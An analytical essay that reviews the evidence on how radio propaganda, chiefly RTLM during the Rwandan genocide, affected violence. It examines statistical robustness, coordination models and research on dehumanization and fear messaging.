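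A null result like this was always fairly likely. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate for total violence is 2.06 times its standard error, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If the true effect were exactly as large as he estimated, an equally precise repeat of the study would reach significance only a little more than half the time. The new result should still lower confidence in an effect on participation, especially if its measures are better.

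The finding about early onset contradicts Straus, who saw little connection between the start of the killing and his rough guesses at the station's range. Hollie Nyseth Nzitatira, who earlier published as Nyseth Brehm, had already reported a link with early onset in a 2014 dissertation. Her finding agrees with the later one, but the two do not come from independent researchers. The strength of local hardliners could explain part of the link, as it could in Straus's data.

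### Villages that resemble their neighbours

A regression on 1,065 villages has less information than the number suggests, because neighbouring villages resemble each other. Ordinary standard errors ignore this and are usually too small. Yanagizawa-Drott used a correction that the economist Timothy Conley proposed in 1999, which allows for correlation between places near each other:

Var(β) = Σᵢ Σⱼ K(dᵢⱼ) · xᵢuᵢ · xⱼuⱼ ÷ (Σᵢ xᵢ²)²

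Here *x* is the part of a village's coverage that the control variables do not explain, and *u* is the regression's error for that village. The formula sums over every pair of villages, *i* and *j*, with a weight K that depends on the distance *d* between them and is zero beyond a chosen cutoff. If nearby villages tend to have similar values of *x* times *u*, the variance increases.

The correction depends on the cutoff, which Yanagizawa-Drott set at 50 kilometres. He reports that his results also hold with a cutoff of 100 kilometres and with errors grouped by district. But Rwanda is only about 200 kilometres across, so either distance leaves few regions that the calculation can treat as independent. *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors* (2026) proposes basing the cutoff on the distance over which the data are correlated.

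Distance may also be the wrong measure of how similar places are, since two distant towns can have more in common than a town and a neighbouring village. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (2025) reports that many common adjustments give badly biased standard errors for this reason.

In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) show how misleading such data can be. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town two unrelated values that varied smoothly across the map. Without a correction for spatial correlation, 38 percent of the regressions gave a *t*-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) above 2, when about 5 percent should have. Conley's correction with a short cutoff helped considerably but still produced too many false positives.

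Conley and Kelly's remedy includes a test with artificial noise. The researcher generates fake versions of the explanatory variable that are as smooth or patchy as the real one, runs the regression on each, and counts how often a fake fits the data as well as the real one. An earlier paper also called *The standard errors of persistence* (Kelly, 2019) applied this idea to 27 studies that trace modern differences between places to the distant past. In most of them, noise commonly fitted the data better than the real variable did. When Conley and Kelly re-ran 30 such studies with better controls for regional trends and more cautious standard errors, only two results remained significant at the 5 percent level.

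Nobody appears to have published a noise test of the radio maps for Rwanda, Germany or Croatia. A more realistic version for radio would be to place imaginary masts on other mountains and calculate the coverage each would have produced. The placebo test with Radio Rwanda is similar to trying one alternative set of masts, but a proper test would try hundreds.

The radio studies have some protection against this problem. The Rwandan commune effects remove broad regional patterns, and most of the German results concern changes over time, so lasting differences between places cancel out. Conley and Kelly mention the link between medieval pogroms and Nazi-era anti-Semitism as a well-known example of persistence research, but do not judge it. Adena and colleagues used that link to identify the towns where Nazi propaganda backfired, but they found the same pattern with votes from 1924.

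The Rwandan results are only narrowly statistically significant. If the standard error were 5 percent larger, the estimate for total violence would no longer be significant. The estimate for militia violence would stay significant with a standard error up to about 35 percent larger.

### When a bad map looks like a spillover

Errors in the coverage map could also make it seem that radio in one village caused violence in the next. Suppose the model predicts no signal in a village that in fact receives RTLM well. Its neighbours often lie on the same side of the same ridge, so their coverage helps predict whether the village really receives the station. The regression will then attribute to the neighbours' radio some of the violence that the village's own radio caused.

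Yanagizawa-Drott calculated how large this false spillover could be. He assumed that there was no real spillover, and that a village's predicted coverage and its neighbours' coverage were both imperfect measures of the village's true coverage. Let δ be the true effect of a village's own coverage, and *h* the share of the variation in predicted coverage that reflects true coverage. A regression that includes only the village's own predicted coverage gives *h* × δ. Kasampalis and colleagues (2013) compared the signal model with actual reception, and their measurements imply that *h* is about 0.8. An estimate of 0.5 would then mean that the true effect is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.62.

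Once neighbours' coverage is in the equation, it picks up part of the effect. Under these assumptions the two coefficients add up to δ:

own coefficient + neighbours' coefficient = 0.62

In the actual data, adding the neighbours reduced the own coefficient for militia violence by about 7 percent, from 0.544 to 0.505. Taking 7 percent off 0.5 leaves 0.46, so map errors alone would give a neighbours' coefficient of 0.62 − 0.46 = 0.16. The regression gave 2.04, with a confidence interval that starts at 0.53, so errors in the map cannot explain the spillover at this level of accuracy.

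Yanagizawa-Drott adds that the conclusion would hold even with *h* at 0.4, because the false spillover would be only 0.42. But that calculation leaves the true effect at 0.62. If the map were that inaccurate, an estimate of 0.5 would imply a true effect of 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25, and the false spillover would be about 1.25 − 0.46 = 0.79. This is inside the confidence interval, so the check no longer rules out zero spillover, although 0.79 is still much less than 2.04.

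The lower accuracy may be realistic, because the regression uses only the 28 percent of the variation in coverage that lies within communes. If the map's errors are independent from village to village, most of them remain in that 28 percent, and *h* falls from 0.8 to roughly 0.4. It would fall less if nearby villages shared the same errors. Yanagizawa-Drott also notes that some errors should cancel out because he averages the signal over each village's whole area.

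Another interpretation is possible because, as Danning points out, the gacaca courts tried people where they had committed the crime, not where they lived. If men who heard RTLM at home walked to the next village to kill, the records there would include them. The broadcasts would then have led to killings beyond the reach of the signal, but that would not mean anyone from the second village had joined in.

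### Transmitters, accusations and logarithms

Yanagizawa-Drott and Straus relied on conflicting accounts of how powerful the Mount Muhe transmitter was. In open country, a transmitter with ten times the power reaches about three times as far.

The government agency that supplied Yanagizawa-Drott's transmitter data did not have the exact position of the Muhe antenna, so he worked it out from the antenna's height above sea level. He also left out some villages near the northern and northeastern borders, where the software gave wrong predictions. These villages had only 1.9 percent of the accused, and including them does not change his main results. An error in the mast's power would matter more because it would change how many villages appear to have had a signal, though a village behind a ridge would still have had worse reception than one in front of it.

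The number of people accused is another imperfect measure, but RTLM could not have encouraged the accusations, because it went off the air years before the gacaca courts opened.

Adding one to every village's count before taking the logarithm creates a different problem, because going from no accused to one then counts as much as going from 99 to 199. Yanagizawa-Drott found similar results when he dropped the 20 villages where nobody was accused, so the estimate for total violence does not depend heavily on them.

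Logarithms also give a 10 percent increase the same weight in a village with 20 accused as in one with 2,000, while the national total depends mostly on villages with many accused. The sensitivity of his plain-count results to extreme villages is therefore a bigger problem for the figure of 51,000 people than for the conclusion that RTLM had some effect. Only 104 of the 1,065 villages had a signal over at least half their area, so there is little direct evidence about the effect of full coverage.

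### The results that reach print

Journals are more likely to publish a clear effect than a null result, and researchers can choose among many samples, controls and outcomes. Conley and Kelly say that such choices might push a *t*-statistic past 1.96, but are unlikely to push it to 4 or 5. The Rwandan estimate for total violence has a *t*-statistic of 2.06, which is low enough that selection could matter.

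However, the finding changed little as Yanagizawa-Drott revised the paper. An early abstract, quoted by Good Authority in 2011, put the effect of full coverage at 65 to 77 percent, compared with 62 to 69 percent in the final version. The estimate of spillovers came later, which left more room for choices about distances and controls. Some null results have also been published. For example, Danning cites Crabtree and colleagues (2015), who found no association between West German television and protests in East Germany.

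### From the firmest finding to the weakest

1. Radio changed the Nazi vote, in the direction that suited whoever controlled it. The same transmitters carried opposite messages, and there are records of who subscribed.
2. Coughlin cost Roosevelt votes in 1936. Wang could compare each county with its own vote four years earlier and had data on listening.
3. Serbian radio made some Croats more hostile to Serbs. A randomised experiment supports this, but the estimated effect on votes depends on 16 villages.
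4. RTLM increased militia violence in the villages that could receive it. The survey of child deaths supports this, but it ranks below the others because the 2024 study found no link with participation.
5. RTLM made the killing start sooner. The evidence uses newer data, but it is harder to separate from the influence of local hardliners.
6. RTLM accounted for about a tenth of all participation. This total includes the weaker evidence on individual violence, and after the 2024 study, zero belongs in the plausible range.
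7. RTLM increased militia violence in neighbouring villages. This depends on very small differences in coverage and on a map accurate enough to measure them.

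## Do broadcasts change minds or coordinate action?

Even a precise estimate of how much violence RTLM caused would not show why listeners took part. Propaganda can change attitudes, meaning what people believe or want. It can also coordinate people by changing what they expect their neighbours and the authorities to do, so that they act together whatever they privately believe. If coordination matters most, a broadcast can lead people to kill without changing their attitudes, and the same words sent to each person in private might have no effect.

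The Rwandan evidence fits coordination among militias and recruitment by word of mouth about equally well. The most direct evidence that public listening differs from private listening comes from an experiment on domestic violence in a Mexican town.

### Three reasons to join an attack

RTLM called Tutsi cockroaches and presented killing them as self-defence. A listener might have come to hate his neighbours, or to believe that he had to strike first.

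Listeners also learned from the broadcasts what the authorities would reward and punish. Yanagizawa-Drott describes how, after the extremists took power, RTLM made it clear that the government would not protect Tutsi or punish people who killed them and took their property. One perpetrator he quotes remembered bringing home more looted sheet metal than anyone could count, while "the taxmen ignored us". Refusing to take part was dangerous, because the station treated Hutu who held back as accomplices of the enemy, and soldiers and militiamen killed thousands of Hutu opponents.

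A listener also knew that people nearby were hearing the same thing. If he expected most of them to join, he had less to fear from the victims and more to fear from staying at home.

These reasons overlap. An announcement that the government wants all Tutsi dead might persuade a man who trusts the government, reassure one who fears prison for killing, and lead both to expect others to join in. Even a government's authority depends partly on such expectations. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that a group will obey a man who claims to be in charge if each member expects the others to obey him.

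### One person in a hundred

A small change in people's willingness to act can have a very large effect when they watch each other before acting. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must join a riot before that person will. The threshold reflects everything the person might gain or lose by rioting.

Imagine 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That threshold is 0 for the first person, 1 for the second, 2 for the third and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and the riot grows one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

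If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody else joins. The two crowds are almost identical, yet Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker's work.

In general, the process follows the equation

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of people rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than x. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

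If a broadcast lowered every threshold above zero in the second crowd by 1, perhaps by reporting that the police would stay away, two people would then have a threshold of 1. They would follow the first rioter, making three, and someone would always be ready to join until all 100 were rioting. The broadcast would need to reach only one of those two people to have this effect. If it reached everyone except them, no one would join the first rioter.

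The riot can also spread without any change in thresholds. If the broadcast leads everyone to expect two others to riot, the two people with a threshold of 2 will act at once, alongside the first rioter. The person with a threshold of 3 then joins those three, and the rest follow. Someone who only counted rioters could not tell whether the broadcast had made people more willing to riot or had changed how many others they expected to riot.

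Friendships change the result too. In another of Granovetter's examples, a man will join a riot once half the crowd has joined, and 48 of 100 people have. He knows 20 of the 100, and 15 of those friends are rioting. If he counts each friend twice as much as a stranger, the share of rioters looks to him like 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so he joins. Rwandan perpetrators' accounts of being recruited through relatives and neighbours are consistent with this example.

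Chance also affects whether violence spreads. Granovetter imagines drawing crowds of 100 at random from a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent. In just over half of those crowds, either nobody riots or only one person does. A calm village and a violent one may therefore have had much the same attitudes. Nobody has measured thresholds in Rwanda, so the model shows only what could have happened there.

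### Knowing that others know

Chwe explains coordination using the example of two colleagues on a crowded bus. A friend calls to them from the pavement to come for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. Both hear the friend, but if neither can tell whether the other has heard, both may stay on. Even if one sees the other look up, he may wonder whether the other knows that he heard too. Eye contact solves the problem because each then sees that the other knows he heard.

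The invitation has become common knowledge, which means that both people know about it, both know that both know, and so on without end. People rarely think through more than a few of these steps. When they witness a public event together, they take the rest for granted.

Private messages do not create common knowledge, even if their wording is identical. During the 1996 US Republican primary, Bob Dole's campaign paid for more than ten thousand phone calls to Iowa voters attacking a rival's tax plan. A spokesperson defended the calls by saying they matched the campaign's television commercials. Chwe replies that someone who received a call had little idea whether anyone else had, whereas someone who saw a commercial knew that many others were seeing it.

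Like a commercial, a radio broadcast reaches many people at once. Rwandans who listened to RTLM in groups could see who else was hearing it, while someone listening alone could only assume that his neighbours had tuned in. Nobody could be sure that the others believed what they heard.

### A model of radio and violence

In a 2009 draft, Yanagizawa-Drott built these ideas into a formal model of a village where Hutu decide whether to attack Tutsi. Someone who stays out gets a payoff of zero. Someone who joins gets

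u = θ + α × h ÷ t

Here θ is the part of the value of attacking that doesn't depend on how many others join. It includes loot, hatred and the risk of punishment. The share of Hutu who join is h, and t is the number of Tutsi per Hutu. If α is positive, attacking becomes more worthwhile as others join, for example because a large group is safer. If α is negative, it becomes less worthwhile, perhaps because more people share the loot.

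In this model, nobody knows the exact value of attacking, θ. Each person has a private impression of it, and those with a radio also hear a public signal, p. Radio listeners average the two, giving more weight to the more precise one. Propaganda is a public signal that θ is high.

Someone without a radio joins if he thinks θ is above a cutoff. A person exactly at the cutoff expects half the others to be more willing than he is, so for him h is ½. Setting his payoff to zero gives

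cutoff = −α ÷ 2t

Yanagizawa-Drott illustrates the model with a true θ of −1, a radio signal of 0 and one Tutsi for every four Hutu. Private impressions are four times as precise as the signal. If α is 0.3, the cutoff is −0.6. People without a radio think attacking is worth about −1, which is below the cutoff, so they stay at home.

A typical listener gives the broadcast a weight of one fifth, which raises his estimate from −1 to −0.8. That is still below −0.6, so the message alone has not persuaded him. But he also knows that the other listeners have heard it, and he will join if

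−0.8 + 1.2 × h > 0

He needs more than two thirds of the village's Hutu to join. Since people without a radio will stay out, this can happen only if more than two thirds have one. At 50 percent coverage almost nobody attacks, while at 70 percent nearly every listener does. The message and each listener's estimate of θ are the same in both villages.

If there are two Tutsi for every five Hutu, the condition becomes −0.8 + 0.75 × h > 0. This fails even with full participation, so the broadcast has no effect at any level of coverage.

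Without interaction between participants (α = 0), violence would rise in a straight line with coverage, and the size of the Tutsi minority would make no difference. If α were negative, each increase in coverage would add less violence than the one before, at least at first, and the effect of coverage would be larger where the minority was larger. Very good independent information removes the effect of radio in every version of the model, so the finding that RTLM had no effect in the most literate communes cannot show which mechanism was at work.

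The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that people without radios do not know that others have heard the broadcast, which is unlikely in a village where neighbours pass on the news. It also combines hatred and fear of punishment in θ, so it cannot tell them apart. But it helps to set out what each mechanism would predict:

| What the broadcast changes | As coverage rises in a village | Nearby villages without a signal | Listeners who reject the message |
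|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs or hatred | Steady increase in violence | No effect unless listeners repeat the message | No effect, or backfire |
| Expected rewards and punishments | Steady increase | No effect unless news of them spreads | May join for gain or from fear |
| Expectations of neighbours | Little effect, then a jump | More violence if people join across village boundaries | May join if they expect most others to |

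### What the Rwandan data can separate

The 2009 draft concludes from two patterns that RTLM worked partly as a "coordination device": violence jumped at high coverage, and the effect was weaker where there were more Tutsi. The model predicts both patterns together, but in the published article militia violence shows only the jump and individual violence shows only the weaker effect. This weakens the case for the model, although the estimates are too imprecise to disprove it.

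A jump could also have other causes. Yanagizawa-Drott notes that people may believe a message more strongly when their neighbours repeat it, so attitude change could accelerate at high coverage. Coverage also measures land area, not listeners. If most houses in a village stood where reception was worst, the number of listeners would jump at high coverage, which could produce the same pattern even if each listener responded independently.

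The estimated spillover of militia violence into neighbouring villages is consistent with coordination, since joining a militia is more attractive when people nearby have already joined. But the violence may also have spread because listeners told people in other villages what they had heard, or because people there saw looters go unpunished. Yanagizawa-Drott says that separating these explanations is beyond the scope of his article.

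Radio in nearby villages had no clear spillover effect on individual violence, which counts against the simplest version of word of mouth, since news that the government wanted Tutsi dead should have influenced ordinary villagers as well as militiamen. Militias may have needed both the news and someone to organise them. Weak evidence, significant only at the 10 percent level, also suggests that radio in a village and radio nearby reinforced each other, because the two together were associated with a larger militia share of the violence.

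The economist Thorsten Rogall concludes that the mere presence of armed militiamen in a village led civilians to take part in the killing. According to the American Economic Association, heavy rain during the genocide made dirt roads hard to use, and the areas it affected had fewer militiamen and fewer civilian killers. The association adds that civilians would probably have overwhelmed the militiamen if they had resisted. Resistance also required coordination, because a villager who resisted alone was likely to die.

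Rogall's result is hard to reconcile with the spillover estimate. If radio in one village led militiamen to go to the next, and their arrival drew in civilians, individual violence should have risen there too. That effect may be too small to detect in Yanagizawa-Drott's data, or the militia spillover may be overestimated.

### Does backfire prove that radio changed minds?

Radio reduced denunciations in Germany's less anti-Semitic towns, which Adena and colleagues treat as evidence that it did more than coordinate action. If listeners had learned only that the regime approved of denunciations and that others would make them, those who disliked the message could have ignored it, and denunciations should have risen or stayed the same. The fall suggests that the broadcasts made some listeners more opposed to persecution.

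This rules out a simple account in which radio made persecution look safer and more popular everywhere, but it doesn't rule out coordination altogether, because people can also coordinate on refusing. Suppose most people in a tolerant town privately dislike the persecution but will shun informers only if their neighbours do. If everyone hears a broadcast and many complain about it the next day, people could learn how widespread the dislike is. Denunciations would then fall even though nobody had changed their mind about Jews.

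Fewer deportations and letters could also mean that the broadcasts led some Jews to hide or emigrate sooner, rather than that non-Jewish listeners reacted against the regime. This would explain the pattern only if it happened more often in tolerant towns, for instance because neighbours there were more willing to help. Attitude change is the simpler explanation, but the data do not establish it.

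Even if the broadcasts changed minds in tolerant towns by disgusting listeners, the same broadcasts may have worked elsewhere by assuring committed anti-Semites that others shared their views.

The threat to people who refused may be one reason RTLM did not backfire in the same way. Germans who disliked the broadcasts could usually choose not to inform on anyone, but a militia might still come to the home of a Hutu who disliked RTLM.

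### The same soap opera in public and in private

In 2013, the political scientist Eric Arias compared public with private listening by giving people the same programme in different settings. He worked with UNESCO in San Bartolomé Quialana, a town of about 2,500 people in southern Mexico, and published the results in 2019. The programme was a 57-minute audio soap opera against domestic violence, set in the town.

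The town hall's loudspeaker reached only some homes, because steep slopes blocked the sound. Outside its range, Arias's team gave randomly chosen households the programme on a CD and presented it as an exclusive preview, so that listeners would not think others were hearing it. The remaining households there received nothing. Within range, everyone could hear the broadcast, and the team also invited randomly chosen households to listen together near the town hall.

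Over the next few days, the team surveyed 340 people in 200 households. The CD had no detectable effect, although every household that received it apparently listened. People invited to the meeting differed from the CD group in several ways:

- They were more likely to think that the community saw violence against women as a serious problem, by 0.65 standard deviations.
- They were 20 percentage points more likely to say they would intervene if a neighbour beat his wife.
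- They were 20 points more likely to sign a petition for a support group.

The loudspeaker alone also changed what people thought their neighbours believed, but its effect on their own attitudes and actions was less clear.

The soap opera included lines saying that the people of Quialana thought beating women was wrong. The CD group heard those lines too, so hearing in private what others believed was not enough, as one would expect from Chwe's argument.

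The comparison between the meeting and the CD has an important weakness, because it also compares two parts of town. Arias randomly chose who received a CD or an invitation, but the slopes determined who could hear the loudspeaker. The two areas looked similar on the characteristics he checked, and the results held among households within 300 metres of the town hall. Only about a quarter of the invited households attended, and people could discuss the programme afterwards, so conversation may explain part of the effect.

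People who listened in public may also have learned which answers were now respectable without changing how they behaved at home. The survey did not measure domestic violence, and people invited to the meeting became less hopeful that it would decline. But a change in what people will say in front of others is a form of coordination, and it may be enough to determine whether someone joins a crowd.

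### Compulsory Saturdays in Rwanda

Long before RTLM went on air, Rwandan villagers had to gather every Saturday for *umuganda*, a programme of community work and political meetings. Officials used it for propaganda in the years before the genocide. In *Preparing for genocide*, Bonnier, Poulsen and colleagues (2020) tested whether these meetings made civilians more likely to take part in the killing.

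Bonnier and colleagues had no attendance records for the meetings, so they used rain as a proxy. According to NCID, a research centre at the University of Navarra in Spain, they counted Saturdays with heavy rain between October 1990 and March 1994, assuming that rain made meetings unpleasant or led officials to cancel them. Their working paper reports that each additional rainy Saturday was associated with 5 percent lower civilian participation in the genocide. Rain on other days of the week made little difference, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Research investigates how political elites can prepare civilians for genocide*. The Saturday result is therefore unlikely to reflect rain's effect on harvests.

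Two fewer rainy Saturdays would raise participation by about 11 percent. In Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in RTLM coverage raised individual violence by roughly the same amount. The rainfall effect is surprisingly large, since the period included about 180 Saturdays and rain would not have stopped every meeting. Its direction is more believable than its size. Rain could also have disrupted anything else people usually did on Saturdays.

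The meetings could have influenced villagers in all the ways that radio could. Villagers heard propaganda, learned what officials wanted and saw their neighbours hearing the same message. They also got used to turning out when an official called them, which broadcasts alone could not achieve. By April 1994, when RTLM told listeners to go to "work" against the Tutsi, most of them had years of practice doing what local authorities asked, alongside the same neighbours.

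## What do genocidal broadcasts say, and which messages matter?

RTLM's most common inflammatory statements were about rebel atrocities and supposed Tutsi plots, though the station is notorious for calling Tutsi cockroaches and urging listeners to kill them. The frequency of a message does not show how much violence it caused. Experiments suggest that comparing a group to animals makes people more willing to harm it, though only in mild ways. The evidence on the effects of fear, the more common theme, comes mainly from theory and from what perpetrators said afterwards.

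### Counting what RTLM said

Mary Kimani (2007), in *RTLM: The Medium that Became a Tool for Mass Murder*, categorized the contents of 72 RTLM transcripts. Reports of atrocities by the RPF and allegations of Tutsi conspiracies were the most common inflammatory statements, ahead of direct calls to kill. The station's own presenters made many of the inflammatory statements.

According to *Studying “Radio Machete”*, Kimani had gathered about 200 tapes but analysed only those with English or French transcripts. Other researchers faced the same limit. The critique lists 365 surviving transcripts from RTLM and Radio Rwanda in Kinyarwanda, the national language, and 223 of them had no translation online.

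Many of the translations are excerpts or summaries. Some translators picked the most extreme passages and skipped what they thought unimportant, so the collection probably makes RTLM look more consistently extreme than it was. Prosecutors had particular reason to want explicit calls to kill. If the selection favoured those, it is more striking that Kimani still counted more atrocity reports than calls to kill. But a count of all the recordings could give a different result.

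Counting single words is even less reliable. RTLM used the Kinyarwanda verb *gukora*, "to work", both literally and to mean killing, and at least 18 translators worked on the transcripts in one archive. McDoom searched more than 400,000 words of RTLM transcripts for terms such as *inyenzi* (cockroach), but those transcripts covered only 55 of the station's 361 days on air.

Most of this research also ignores Radio Rwanda. *Studying "Radio Machete"* reports that the station's more moderate staff gradually left, and that by the start of the genocide it and RTLM were broadcasting similarly extreme material. If so, Yanagizawa-Drott's placebo test should have shown that Radio Rwanda's signal also increased violence, but he found no clear effect. His estimate may be too imprecise, or RTLM may have had more influence because of its livelier style or what it broadcast before April. The comparison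 between the stations therefore does not establish that RTLM's words increased the violence.

### Comparing people to vermin

*Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (Over, 2019) describes the standard account of dehumanization. In this account, people come to see members of another group as similar to animals or objects, and this weakens the inhibitions that normally stop them from harming other humans.

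Over doubts both steps. Propagandists who compare people to vermin usually also accuse them of things no animal could do. A Nazi text from 1939 described Jews as weeds, parasites and worms, but also as swindlers and thieves. Swindling requires a human mind, and the group seems dangerous because of the cunning and malice attributed to that mind. Seeing a creature as less than human also doesn't necessarily lead people to harm it, since people take good care of their pets.

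Over suggests that animal comparisons are simply efficient insults. Calling someone a louse implies that the person is threatening, contaminating and of low status, and should be exterminated. The listener can still believe that the person is human.

Psychologists who study dehumanization objected to Over's argument. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, accused Over of attacking a straw man. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, thought Over's challenges were exaggerated but found the suggestions for further research useful.

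Part of the disagreement is about motive. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) distinguish harming people for gain from harming them because they seem to deserve it. They define dehumanization as failing to recognise that someone has intentions, feelings and moral emotions. They argue that someone who wants to punish a victim needs the victim to be capable of feeling guilt and understanding the punishment.

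In one survey, people who saw less humanity in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of using them (the correlation between perceived humanity and approval was −0.39). But perceived humanity was unrelated to approval of killing murderers and enemy soldiers (−0.01).

Rai and colleagues then asked 363 people to imagine breaking a stranger's thumb. Some read that they would get $2 million for it, and others that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. The stranger was either "a man" or a man named John whose appearance and personality were described. People offered the money were more willing to hurt the anonymous man than John (average ratings of 4.64 and 3.90). When the motive was punishment, the description made no clear difference (4.04 and 4.13).

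This support is weaker than it appears. The difference in the description's effect between the two motives fell short of the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.086). The experiment also removed personal details instead of adding insults, so it provides little evidence about the effect of calling someone a cockroach.

If Rai and colleagues are right, dehumanization should have influenced Rwandans who killed for land or loot more than those who thought they were punishing traitors. Many perpetrators gave several motives, so the theory makes no simple prediction about them. But RTLM's stories of Tutsi plots portrayed Tutsi as malicious and capable of planning, which fits killing as punishment better than a message that Tutsi had no minds worth considering would.

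### What an animal insult changes

In *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability*, Enock and Over (2023) tested insults directly by showing 208 people in Britain negative comments about two fictional political parties. The comments about one party also called its members rats, snakes, cockroaches or other animals. Participants then rated each party's character and said how much they would support measures against it, such as dissolving it or limiting its funding.

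Support for such measures averaged 58.2 out of 100 for the party described with animal insults and 47.3 for the other. The insults led people to see the party's members as less cultured and open-minded and more corrupt and arrogant. But they did not lower people's overall ratings of the members on uniquely human traits, which include corruption and arrogance. A second study, which asked about emotions instead of traits, also found no loss of perceived humanity.

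The experiment shows that the animal words had an effect of their own, because the comments about both parties were otherwise similarly hostile. The explanation for that effect is less certain. Thinking badly of a party and wanting to restrict it are closely related attitudes, so it is not surprising that one predicted the other. The result also may not extend to violence, since signing a petition against an invented party is very different from attacking a neighbour.

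*The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,773 people on opposing sides of real conflicts, including Russians and Ukrainians, Israelis and Palestinians, and Hindus and Muslims in India. Participants rated how human they considered the other side, using a picture of human evolution from an ape-like ancestor to an upright person. They also said whether they supported extreme violence, which for Israelis and Palestinians included killing everyone on the other side.

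The more people dehumanized the other side, the more likely they were to support such violence, even after the researchers accounted for dislike, hatred and the belief that the other side was immoral or stupid. Across all the samples, an increase of one standard deviation in dehumanization went with an increase of 0.31 standard deviations in support for violence.

The researchers also asked 1,180 people who had given low ratings whether they meant them literally, and 59 percent said they did. Over's account does not explain this well, although an angry person may stand by an insult when asked about it.

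This correlation could also arise because people who already want to kill an enemy find reasons to call that enemy subhuman. Landry and colleagues report a further experiment with 753 Americans in which dehumanization did increase support for violence.

These results conflict less than the debate about them suggests. Some people in violent conflicts do seem to regard their enemies as less than human, and those people are more willing to support atrocities, but this doesn't show that a few animal insults can create that belief. In Enock and Over's experiment, which is closer to what a broadcaster does, insults made a group seem worse but not less human. Neither study measured violence.

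### Did dehumanization come before the killing?

If dehumanization removes inhibitions, it should increase before mass killing begins. *Dehumanization and mass violence* (Landry, Orr and Mere, 2022) looked for this increase in 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945. In passages about Jews, it counted "experience" words, which describe feelings, such as *hurt* and *enjoy*, and "agency" words, which describe thought and intention, such as *plan* and *think*. It dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces began killing Jewish civilians indiscriminately in the occupied east.

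Before July 1941, experience words became rarer in passages about Jews but more common in other passages from the same texts. This fits the idea that propagandists increasingly ignored Jews' capacity to suffer. After July 1941, agency words about Jews became more common, especially words for planning and evil. Landry and colleagues suggest that propagandists were now presenting Jews as demons, both subhuman and cunning.

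The rise in agency words is weak evidence of a change in how the propaganda portrayed Jews, because these words jumped by nearly the same amount in passages about Jews (0.47) as in the others (0.45). Afterwards, their use fell in the other passages and appeared to rise in those about Jews, though that rise was not clearly statistically significant.

The earlier decline in experience words is also uncertain. The researchers had enough text for only 58 of 210 months, and most of the missing months came before the killing began. They worked from English translations, and one person chose the passages. They call their results suggestive. Even a well-documented decline would not show what readers believed, because it would only describe how propagandists wrote.

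The sociologist Aliza Luft, who has studied Rwandans who killed some Tutsi and saved others, argues that dehumanization can develop as people take part in violence. A man who kills under pressure may come to think of his victims as less than human because this makes what he did easier to live with. So when perpetrators later say they did not see Tutsi as people, this doesn't prove they felt that way before their first attack.

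### Kill or be killed

A fear message tells listeners that the other group is about to attack and that they must act first. RTLM linked the RPF's advance to Rwanda's past. Li quotes the presenter Kantano Habimana telling listeners in January 1994 that they were losing what they had fought for in 1959, when a Hutu uprising began the overthrow of the Tutsi elite. Another presenter, Georges Ruggiu, recalled that managers explicitly told staff to make such comparisons. One farmer told Li that he had feared a repeat of 1959.

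In *The Rationality of Fear* (1999), Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast explain why such a message can work on people who doubt it. They argue that leaders about to lose power have reason to provoke a conflict, and that ordinary people cannot tell whether the other side is dangerous. If the danger would be catastrophic, even a small chance that it is real can make violence seem prudent.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose a man believes that his Tutsi neighbours might help the rebels kill his family. Let *p* be the probability that they would, *L* his loss if they did, and *C* the cost of joining an attack on them, including danger, guilt and possible punishment. If he thinks the attack would remove the threat, he has reason to join when

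*p* × *L* > *C*

If *L* is 100 and *C* is 5, he will join when he thinks the probability is above 5 percent. At first he puts it at 2 percent, so his expected loss from staying at home is 2, which is less than *C*, and he does nothing.

Then he hears that Tutsi elsewhere have helped the rebels massacre Hutu. He thinks he would hear such a report with a probability of 60 percent if his neighbours were dangerous and 20 percent if they were not. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

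(0.02 × 0.6) ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.2) = 0.058

His expected loss from staying at home is now 5.8, which is more than he would lose by attacking. He joins the attack even though he still thinks there is a 94 percent chance that his neighbours are harmless.

The result depends on how far he trusts the station. Suppose he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it would broadcast such a report regardless of the facts. The report is then 80 percent likely if his neighbours are dangerous and 60 percent likely if they are not, so hearing it raises his estimate that they are dangerous to only 2.6 percent, and he stays at home. Hearing the same station repeat the story should not change his mind either, since a station that would invent one massacre could invent several. Real listeners may not reason so carefully, and the RPF did kill civilians, which made invented reports more believable.

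The calculation also shows how fear and impunity could work together. If the station convinces him that nobody will punish him, *C* might fall from 5 to 1.5. He will then attack at his original estimate of 2 percent, even though he is no more afraid than before.

The weak point is the assumption that killing his neighbours would make him safer. The danger came from an army, and killing a farmer's children would not stop it. RTLM had to persuade listeners that ordinary Tutsi and the rebels were the same enemy to make attacks on civilians look like self-defence. It did this partly by also calling Tutsi in general *inkotanyi*, a nickname for RPF fighters.

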